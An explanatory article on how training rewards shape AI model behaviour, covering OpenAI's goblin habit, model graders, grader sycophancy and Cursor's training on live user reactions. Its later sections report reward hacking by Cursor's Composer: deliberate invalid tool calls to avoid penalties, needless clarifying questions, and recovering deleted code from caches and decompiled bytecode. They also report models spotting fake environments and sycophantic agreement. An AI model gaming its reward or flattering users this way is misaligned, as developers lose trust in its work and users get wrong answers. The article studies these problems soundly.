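"Nerdy" was one of the styles that ChatGPT users could select. In the style's system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and it trained its models with a reward for this style. OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that it hadn't realised the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

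The first signs came in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but the increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time the company looked at which conversations the words appeared in.

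The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. But a third of the mentions were in responses to people who weren't using the setting.

The system prompt could have explained the concentration by itself, since it asked for playful language. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs without them. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference.

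OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion.

The way language models calculate word probabilities may explain why the proportions matched. A model gives every possible next word a score, and each word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score therefore multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor in every context. We would expect equal relative increases if training had made "goblin" more likely in general, rather than specifically in Nerdy conversations. Most of the additional mentions could still be in Nerdy responses, because doubling a high rate adds more mentions than doubling a low one.

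OpenAI didn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, so another part of training could have raised both rates. The Nerdy reward is still the most likely cause, because it tended to give higher scores to responses with creature words.

### A loop through the model's own outputs

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal habit.
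3. The model shows the habit more often in its later training attempts.
4. Developers use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model trained on those examples picks up the habit even more readily.

This loop ran through the model's own outputs, not through changes in what users wanted. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that talking to ChatGPT made people want more goblins, and some users complained. OpenAI also didn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward or say who or what produced the scores. Its description of the reward as a signal "originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality" could fit a model grader with written instructions.

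How much such a loop amplifies a habit depends on how much of its models' output a developer reuses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 1,000 replies in the other training data mentions a goblin, and that reinforcement learning doubles whatever rate a model starts with. If 40% of the SFT examples for each new model come from the previous one, the starting rate rises towards 3 in 1,000 and levels off. Reinforcement learning then doubles it to 6, and the next model starts at 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. If 60% of the examples come from the previous model, the rate never settles at a low level, because the reused examples alone contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the previous model's starting rate. The rate settles at a low level only if the reused share, multiplied by the factor by which reinforcement learning raises the rate, is less than 1.

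After the developer removes the reward, the habit fades gradually. In the 40% case, the first model trained without the reward would still mention goblins in 3 of every 1,000 replies, and the next model would mention them in 1.8 of every 1,000. To remove the habit faster, the developer also has to clean the reused examples.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already retired the Nerdy personality in March. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation showed that the model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common again when it replaced GPT-5.4.

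### Goblins in a coding product

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

Automatic checks cover programming better than any other work, but not completely. A program passes its tests whether or not the accompanying explanation compares a bug to a goblin. Likewise, the plain and flattering maths replies in the earlier example scored the same against the answer key. A style learned from a narrow reward can therefore spread into work that a program scores, as long as the style doesn't cause failures. OpenAI didn't report that the goblin references made GPT-5.5's code worse.

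The effects of a reward for warmth or reassurance could spread the same way. A coding assistant might become more willing to praise a badly planned project while still writing functions that pass their tests. This is a conjecture, since no one has traced flattery from a persona setting to a coding product the way OpenAI traced the goblins.

It would also be harder to trace, because a developer can search its data for "goblin", but no single word identifies flattery. Training examples can also teach a model deference without visibly containing it, as OLMo 3's preference data did. Using separate models for chat and coding, as OpenAI began to do in August 2026, should limit the spread only if the chat model's outputs stay out of the coding model's training data.

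### Grok 4.1: model graders, then live comparisons

The goblins show that the effects of a persona reward can spread, but the main reply to the pessimistic view is that the reward need not come from users. Although no program can check an assistant's tone, users' approval need not shape it if model graders can train it against written rules. Several companies now train this way to some extent.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, announced a new version in xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). It had taken the reinforcement learning system it built for Grok 4 and used it to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It described these reward signals as "non-verifiable" and used advanced reasoning models as reward models to evaluate replies. In xAI's example, a user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The previous Grok expresses sympathy and asks for a favourite memory.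 Grok 4.1 writes about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, assures the user that they gave it a good life, and ends with a heart.

xAI didn't identify the models that acted as graders or explain what they had learned from. Its graders also weren't the only source of reward. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders in post-training. The company's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows it to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop and improve its service. That could include training on them, but the policy doesn't say so.

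xAI still tested Grok 4.1 against human preferences before releasing it. For the first two weeks of November 2025, it sent a growing share of live traffic to preliminary builds and ran blind comparisons with the existing model, and the new model won 64.78% of them. xAI also advertised Grok 4.1's first place on LM Arena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. It didn't say whether these results decided which build it released. If they did, users could still have shaped Grok's personality through the same kind of selection as in OpenAI's A/B tests, even if no user ratings had gone into the graders.

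The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* also reports a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4's sycophancy rate was 0.07. Grok 4.1's was 0.19 when it reasoned first and 0.23 when it didn't, although xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. These questions have known answers, so the increase affected accuracy, not just tone.

The style rewards are a plausible cause, but xAI may have changed other parts of the training too. Independent research offers some support for a connection. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training language models to be warmer could reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

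### Kimi K2: a model that grades itself

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published much more about its grader. Its model Kimi K2 learned maths, coding and logic from verifiable rewards. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own replies and judged which was better, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot calls the judging role the "critic".

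The critic used written rubrics, including one that favoured natural, engaging conversation and another that favoured an objective tone without unwarranted flattery. A stricter rule banned opening a reply with a compliment such as "Good question!" Moonshot's staff wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of task. The critic could weigh most of the rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors", so they didn't fully determine its judgements.

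Those priors came partly from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets, which Moonshot used to train K2 to judge replies before reinforcement learning. Moonshot didn't name the datasets, so they may have included votes or ratings from users of other assistants. But those users were rating old conversations with other models, so K2 couldn't have influenced their ratings.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that a program could check, in the hope that practice at recognising correct answers would also make it a better judge of subjective replies. Among these recipes, this is the most direct attempt to extend the benefits of checkable rewards to tasks that have no answer key. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't compare this critic with one trained without those results, so it is hard to tell how much they helped. Learning to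 recognise a correct proof or program may not teach a model when to disagree with a user about a personal matter such as her marriage.

Moonshot warned that the rules might favour replies that sound confident, because they discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded a single clear answer. Training with a grader that penalises compliments can therefore still make an assistant more persuasive than it should be.

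Banning compliments may also miss the behaviour that matters most, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the assistant's verdict influenced people but its warmth did not. Moonshot published no rubric for whether a reply challenges a user who is wrong. A reply could open without praise, keep a neutral tone and still side with the user.

Moonshot reported that K2 ranked fifth on LM Arena in July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes. It presented this as an evaluation of the finished model and didn't say that users' votes had influenced which version it released.

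### Claude: a written constitution

Anthropic takes the idea of written rules furthest. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document about the values and behaviour that the company wants from its assistant. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which Anthropic can then use to train later Claude models. The constitution asks Claude to speak frankly and out of real care for the user, a standard that a flattering reply should fail.

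Users' approval doesn't directly affect a ranking made this way. If people came to expect more praise from Claude, the constitution would stay the same until someone at Anthropic changed it. The company does plan to revise it and seeks comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

But how Claude interprets the constitution depends on its earlier training. If one version of Claude is slightly too agreeable, it may rank agreeable replies too highly, and the next version may learn from those rankings. That would be another loop through a model's own outputs, like the one that spread the goblins. Anthropic acknowledges that its training doesn't always produce the behaviour the constitution describes. It doesn't say in its explanation whether tests of users' preferences influence which Claude model it releases.

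### How a grader learns to like agreement

A language model used as a grader has usually had preference training, so it may have learned to favour agreeable answers before anyone gives it a rubric. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as graders preferred sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and that reward models were closer to the human rate. A developer who replaces paid annotators with a general-purpose language model could therefore make the reward favour flattery more.

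Reward models can also favor a wrong answer because a user suggested it, even on questions with known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models that could identify the right answer would switch to a wrong one after the user suggested it. The table shows how often each model switched.

| Reward model | Maths word problems (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 |
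| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 23.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 | 21.9 |

All five models switched more often in maths, where a developer could easily use an answer key instead, which would never switch. The researchers also tried to remove the pattern of internal activity associated with agreement, with mixed results. On the maths problems, the smallest Skywork model's rate fell to 42.2%, but the AllenAI model's rose to 88.7%.

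Rubrics can introduce a preference for agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has a fact wrong.

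The researchers chose 20 values that seemed especially likely to cause this problem. For each value, they used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to train two copies of a small Llama model, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to show the opposite and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral grader. The copies trained to show the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing, from 1.7 points at step 500 to nearly 3 at step 1,000.

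The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values to make it large. When they picked 20 values at random, some of the resulting rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Asking a grader to reward kindness therefore won't necessarily make a model sycophantic, but the wording of the criteria matters.

A grader might also pass on habits that its rubric doesn't mention. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the scores a judge model gives can transfer its traits to the model trained on them.

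### The same constitution with three different graders

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested what happens when different models apply the same written principles. They turned Claude's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty. Three open models then ranked sets of replies with the constitution as their guide. For each model, the researchers calculated which weights on 89 of the criteria best predicted its rankings:

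reward = weight 1 × score on criterion 1 + weight 2 × score on criterion 2 + …

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 and positive for Google's Gemma 3. Training on Gemma's rankings would therefore have rewarded sycophancy. Anthropic uses Claude models to rank replies, and this experiment didn't test whether they have the same problem.

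Because the reward was written as a sum, the researchers could see the problem and replace Gemma's positive weight with a penalty. They then measured how much a model's rating of a text shifted when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties made this shift much smaller for all three models, including on arguments, a type of text left out of training. Some of the shift remained, partly because the graders made mistakes.

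Their way of scoring sycophancy also reduces how much the grader has to judge. The program removes the user's opinion from the prompt, has the model answer again, and asks the grader whether the substance of the reply has changed. For the woman who wants to lend her savings to her brother, the grader would compare the advice she gets when she says she hopes for a yes with the advice she gets when she doesn't, without having to judge whether the loan is wise. This is closer to a checkable reward than most rubrics are, although a language model still makes the comparison. The method would miss an assistant that approves of every loan, whatever the user wants.

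Gaebler and colleagues selected the best replies from a fixed set and trained models to imitate them. They didn't test whether a model could learn to exploit the criteria during long reinforcement learning, which is when DeepSeek had problems with its helpfulness reward.

### How users can still affect the result

Even if a grader is biased, flattery from an assistant doesn't make it reward flattery more. Replacing users with graders therefore cuts the user-feedback loop in training, unless the developer keeps retraining the grader on users' reactions. Kimi K2's critic changed during training, but the updates came from verifiable tasks, not from people who had been talking to K2.

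After training, users can still affect an assistant's behaviour through the information it stores about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a short profile of an invented user. Placing a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, more than twice the gap between their contrasting rubrics. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A grader given only conversations without profiles would not detect this behaviour.

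The remaining route is the release decision, where it matters which people a company asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three sets of human preference data to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. Among Chatbot Arena voters, the overall margin was only 8.6 points, and much of the agreement they rewarded was appropriate. But when a user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, the margin rose to 23.4 points. On the same kind of claim, annotators for Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries, preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points.

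Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may choose the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may pay more explicit attention to values. The two groups also saw different conversations, which could explain some of the gap. Still, if a company trains its assistant's personality with a strict grader and then picks the version Arena voters like best, it could bring back some of the agreement the grader had discouraged.

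## Cursor: live user signals in coding, where checks are available

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains on its users' reactions even though tests can check much of a coding model's work. It has trained one model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and another on signals such as what happens to its edits. Some of these signals come close to a test of the code, while others leave more room for influence.

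### Why Cursor wanted real users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a software project and the company scores the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this works well because the computer is fairly easy to simulate. Simulating the person who gives the instructions is much harder, and a model that plays the user introduces its own errors.

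Real requests are often vague. Cursor built its own benchmark from tasks in its engineers' working sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code. The public benchmarks used for comparison have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and a typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines. Several programs could satisfy a short request, and tests can show that one of them works without showing that it is the one the user had in mind.

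Models can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids this problem because there is no fake environment to detect.

### Tab: a reward for accepted suggestions

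Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit while she types, and she presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

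0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version would give a misleading estimate of how to improve it. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

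A code suggestion contains little or no conversation, so Tab has few opportunities to flatter anyone. It could still influence programmers by making them more predictable, as a recommender can by narrowing its audience's interests. Someone who accepts Tab's usual way of writing one function may write the next one the same way, making that edit easier to predict. The reward mostly depends on the current suggestion, so it probably creates only a weak incentive to make programmers predictable. Cursor could look for this effect by comparing how varied programmers' code is after months of using different versions of Tab.

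### Composer: a new version every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method, which it calls "real-time RL", for training Composer. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it to make sure it hasn't become noticeably worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The process takes about five hours.

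Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among people who used its "Auto" setting. The share of edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%.

All of these figures, like those for Tab, come from Cursor, which gave no sample sizes or margins of error. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* includes outside measurements of the later Composer 2.5, but they cover coding ability, speed and cost, so they can't confirm how users reacted to Composer 1.5.

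### What each signal rewards

Whether a programmer keeps an edit depends partly on whether the code works. She usually has to run the code or build on it, and she will probably remove an edit that breaks her project, even if she liked the explanation. A kept edit is therefore much harder to get just by pleasing the user than a heart or a thumbs-up. But code can also stay in a project because nobody has noticed its faults. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to reveal a fault that appears only when the program has thousands of customers.

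A missing complaint is weaker evidence. The user may have stayed quiet because the work was good, or because Composer's response sounded so confident that she didn't check it. She may also have given up and fixed the problem herself. Cursor doesn't explain how it identifies a dissatisfied message, but any method that relies on what users write will miss problems they don't know about, such as a failed test they believe passed.

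Response time can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. But an agent can get faster by checking its work less, so a shorter wait is an improvement only if the quality of the work doesn't drop. Cursor lists response time among its results but doesn't say whether it was part of the reward.

Collecting more reactions doesn't remove these weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. An online course from Daily Dose of Data Science explains that the noise averages out over a large batch while the preference remains. If many users complain less after a confident reply, that tendency would remain too.

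### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Cursor's engineers describe the broken calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without the model planning them. On a task that the model usually fails, negative rewards make its normal attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all its actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. If the developer discards every example with a broken call, training doesn't bring that probability back down. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

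The second habit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't lose points there for code it didn't write. Suppose, as an invented example, that a kept edit earns 1 point, an undone edit loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even if the answer wouldn't help. Cursor says the incentive never reversed and would have made editing fall steeply if left alone. It noticed the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, but didn't publish the new formula.

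Tab's reward has much the same structure, because the model can lose points only by making a suggestion. That suits autocomplete, where a programmer can keep typing if no suggestion appears. A reward that treats inaction as harmless works badly for an agent asked to fix a bug, because the user wants the bug fixed.

Both habits took advantage of how Cursor counted users' reactions, much as goodbyes helped Meta AI collect hearts. Neither depended on changing users' minds. Needless questions can also arise without live users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks in which a simulated user held back information that the model had to ask for. Afterwards, the model asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers reduced the habit with two model graders, one that penalised unnecessary content and another that penalised withholding an answer.

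### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including faults in how Cursor collects and interprets its data. But they argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" for the training system.

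This argument is good for faults that users can see. If Composer breaks a program's main menu, many people will undo the edit or complain, even if the benchmark never tested the menu. Their reactions can also show that an agent is slow or misunderstands short instructions, problems that tests may not measure.

The clarifying questions fit the argument less well. The reward came from real users' sessions and still favoured more questions. Cursor detected the problem because it was also tracking how often Composer edited code. An engineer had to choose that separate measurement and notice that it was moving the wrong way.

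The argument fails when users can't see the fault. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but stores passwords insecurely. The user tries the page, keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so the unsafe code earns a good score. A simulated task with a security test would catch the fault. Wen and colleagues' paid evaluators also missed faults in programs. The simulated users believed lies about failed bookings because they couldn't see the tool's error. Programmers can often inspect the output of Composer's commands, but this protects them only if they do it.

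A feedback loop can also form in coding if users come to trust the agent and catch fewer of its mistakes. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 edits contain a fault, and users find and remove half of the faulty edits, keeping 950 in total. If growing trust means they find only a quarter, they keep 975. The share of edits kept rises by 2.6%, slightly more than the improvement Cursor reported, although the code is no better and 25 more faulty edits remain in people's projects. Training would then do less to discourage the faults that users had stopped looking for.

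Cursor's A/B test would partly guard against mistaking this for progress, because users in both groups should start out equally careful. The comparison would mislead only if one version made its users check less than the other. Cursor could look for this by having independent reviewers inspect a random sample of kept edits from both groups.

### What faster cycles change

A user-feedback loop closes when the same people use the next version, and frequent releases make that happen sooner. Cursor can update Composer four or five times a day, so someone who reacts to one version in the morning could be using the next in the afternoon.

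Frequent updates let Cursor correct a faulty reward and get the retrained model to users the same day, but they may also make gradual changes harder to notice. GPT-4o's turn to flattery was abrupt. If Composer instead became slightly more confident every few hours, users would have no obvious point of comparison. Cursor tests for significant regressions before each release, but each change in a series of small ones could pass.

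However, updating Composer more often doesn't make its users change faster. A programmer's habits and trust probably develop over weeks. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, so training can't directly reward Composer for making her easier to please next month. Frequent updates let training respond sooner to how she has changed, but they don't by themselves increase the model's influence on her.

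### When a test is the reward

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, shows how checkable rewards can go wrong. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. To make one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project while keeping the rest functional. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and its reward depends on whether the project's original tests pass.

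Sometimes the model recovered deleted information instead. In one case, it found a cache left by a tool that checks Python code, worked out the file's format and read a deleted function's signature, which lists its inputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (compiled Java code) to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools.

In a real project, a programmer who had lost some code might be delighted with an assistant that could recover it this way. It counted as reward hacking because the exercise was supposed to teach the model to write the feature itself. The model's description of its work didn't affect the test results, and the shortcut worked without changing anyone's mind. A developer can stop the shortcut by removing the cache, but a user who has learned to trust an agent too much will still trust it after an update.

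Automatic tests also didn't determine how Composer 2.5 communicated. When a message could have been better, Cursor added a short hint at that point and calculated what the model would probably have written with the hint. It then trained the model to write that way without it. Cursor used this method for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, so it could adjust Composer's manner without asking users to rate it.

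Composer 2 had separate rewards for communication and coding style. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. Without the division, style still affects the reward, but a developer who gives style a small weight can expect its effect to stay small.

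### How common is training on users' reactions?

Cursor called its approach to Tab "unusual", saying that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released new models every few months. But Suhr and Artzi had already tried the idea in their 2023 paper, *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an agent on positive and negative reactions from users watching it follow instructions, and its success rate rose by 15.4 percentage points.

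Tencent has since trained a code completion model on the code its own developers ended up with after each suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When the model makes a suggestion, the researchers record the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, they treat whatever is now between those two pieces as the correct answer. Another language model trims it to a suitable length, and further checks remove poor examples. Training on the results raised the acceptance rate for suggestions from 25.7% to 35.7%.

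If a programmer accepts a suggestion without noticing a bug, the bug becomes part of the answer that the next model learns to imitate. Dong and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the final code "irrefutable ground truth". They argue that programmers correct the model's mistakes because they are responsible for the outcome, but programmers can only correct the mistakes they notice. Even so, Echo depends less on users' approval than a thumbs-up does.

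Google used similar signals to evaluate a model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an A/B test between standard Gemini and a version tuned for Google's own engineers. The test measured, among other things, how often engineers accepted the code and how much of it survived. Some engineers looked for ways around the experiment to get the tuned version back. Choosing releases based on such results would expose a model to a feedback loop with its users, as OpenAI's A/B tests did.

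Other work from 2026 uses what people write after a reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each piece of its original reply. The training signal for a piece is

log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The model is less likely to produce the extra words when given the complaint, so training discourages them. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after the model was trained on 14,000 logged conversations. The users in those conversations were talking to older OpenAI models, so Qwen3-8B couldn't have influenced them.

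Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method optimises for whatever the user writing the follow-up wants. This is useful when she wants a shorter answer, but if she objects because the assistant disagreed with her, the same method could train it to agree.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can learn from such reactions while people are using an agent. A judge model reads what happens after each step and scores the step +1, −1 or 0. A passing test counts as success, and a user asking again counts as dissatisfaction. In tests with simulated users from different professions, the agent adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions. With a real person, this could create a very tight feedback loop, because one user's reactions would train the assistant that the same user keeps using. The system also combines checkable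 and user-dependent evidence in one score, so the total reward wouldn't show how much came from each.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tests a simpler signal, penalising a model according to how often the user answers "DontCare" to its questions. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Cappelli (2026) describes how his company sells this kind of training to large businesses, using their customers' feedback and business results to improve models.

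These projects show that the methods are available, but few document a coding product that repeatedly trains on its own users' reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues say developers typically discard follow-up messages. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training agents on outcomes as mainstream, but its examples are mostly test results and other verifiable rewards. Cursor and Tencent are the clearest production cases here. There could be more, since companies don't have to reveal how they use their logs.

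User data can also enter training without becoming a reward. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that SpaceX has acquired Cursor's parent company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens that capture how developers work with code, tools and agents. The model then attempted problems for which engineers had specified how to verify a solution. Training on the developer data doesn't directly reward a model for pleasing anyone, but it can pass on habits that earlier agents and their users developed together.

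As agents take on longer tasks, users will react to a smaller share of what they do. In a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, about 59 per session, with only occasional messages from the user (*Agentic Coding in the Wild*). Cursor's engineers expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help when the result is easy to test. When it isn't, a user who returns after several hours may have little to judge by except the agent's own account of its work, and a reassuring account could influence her more than it would if she reviewed each edit.
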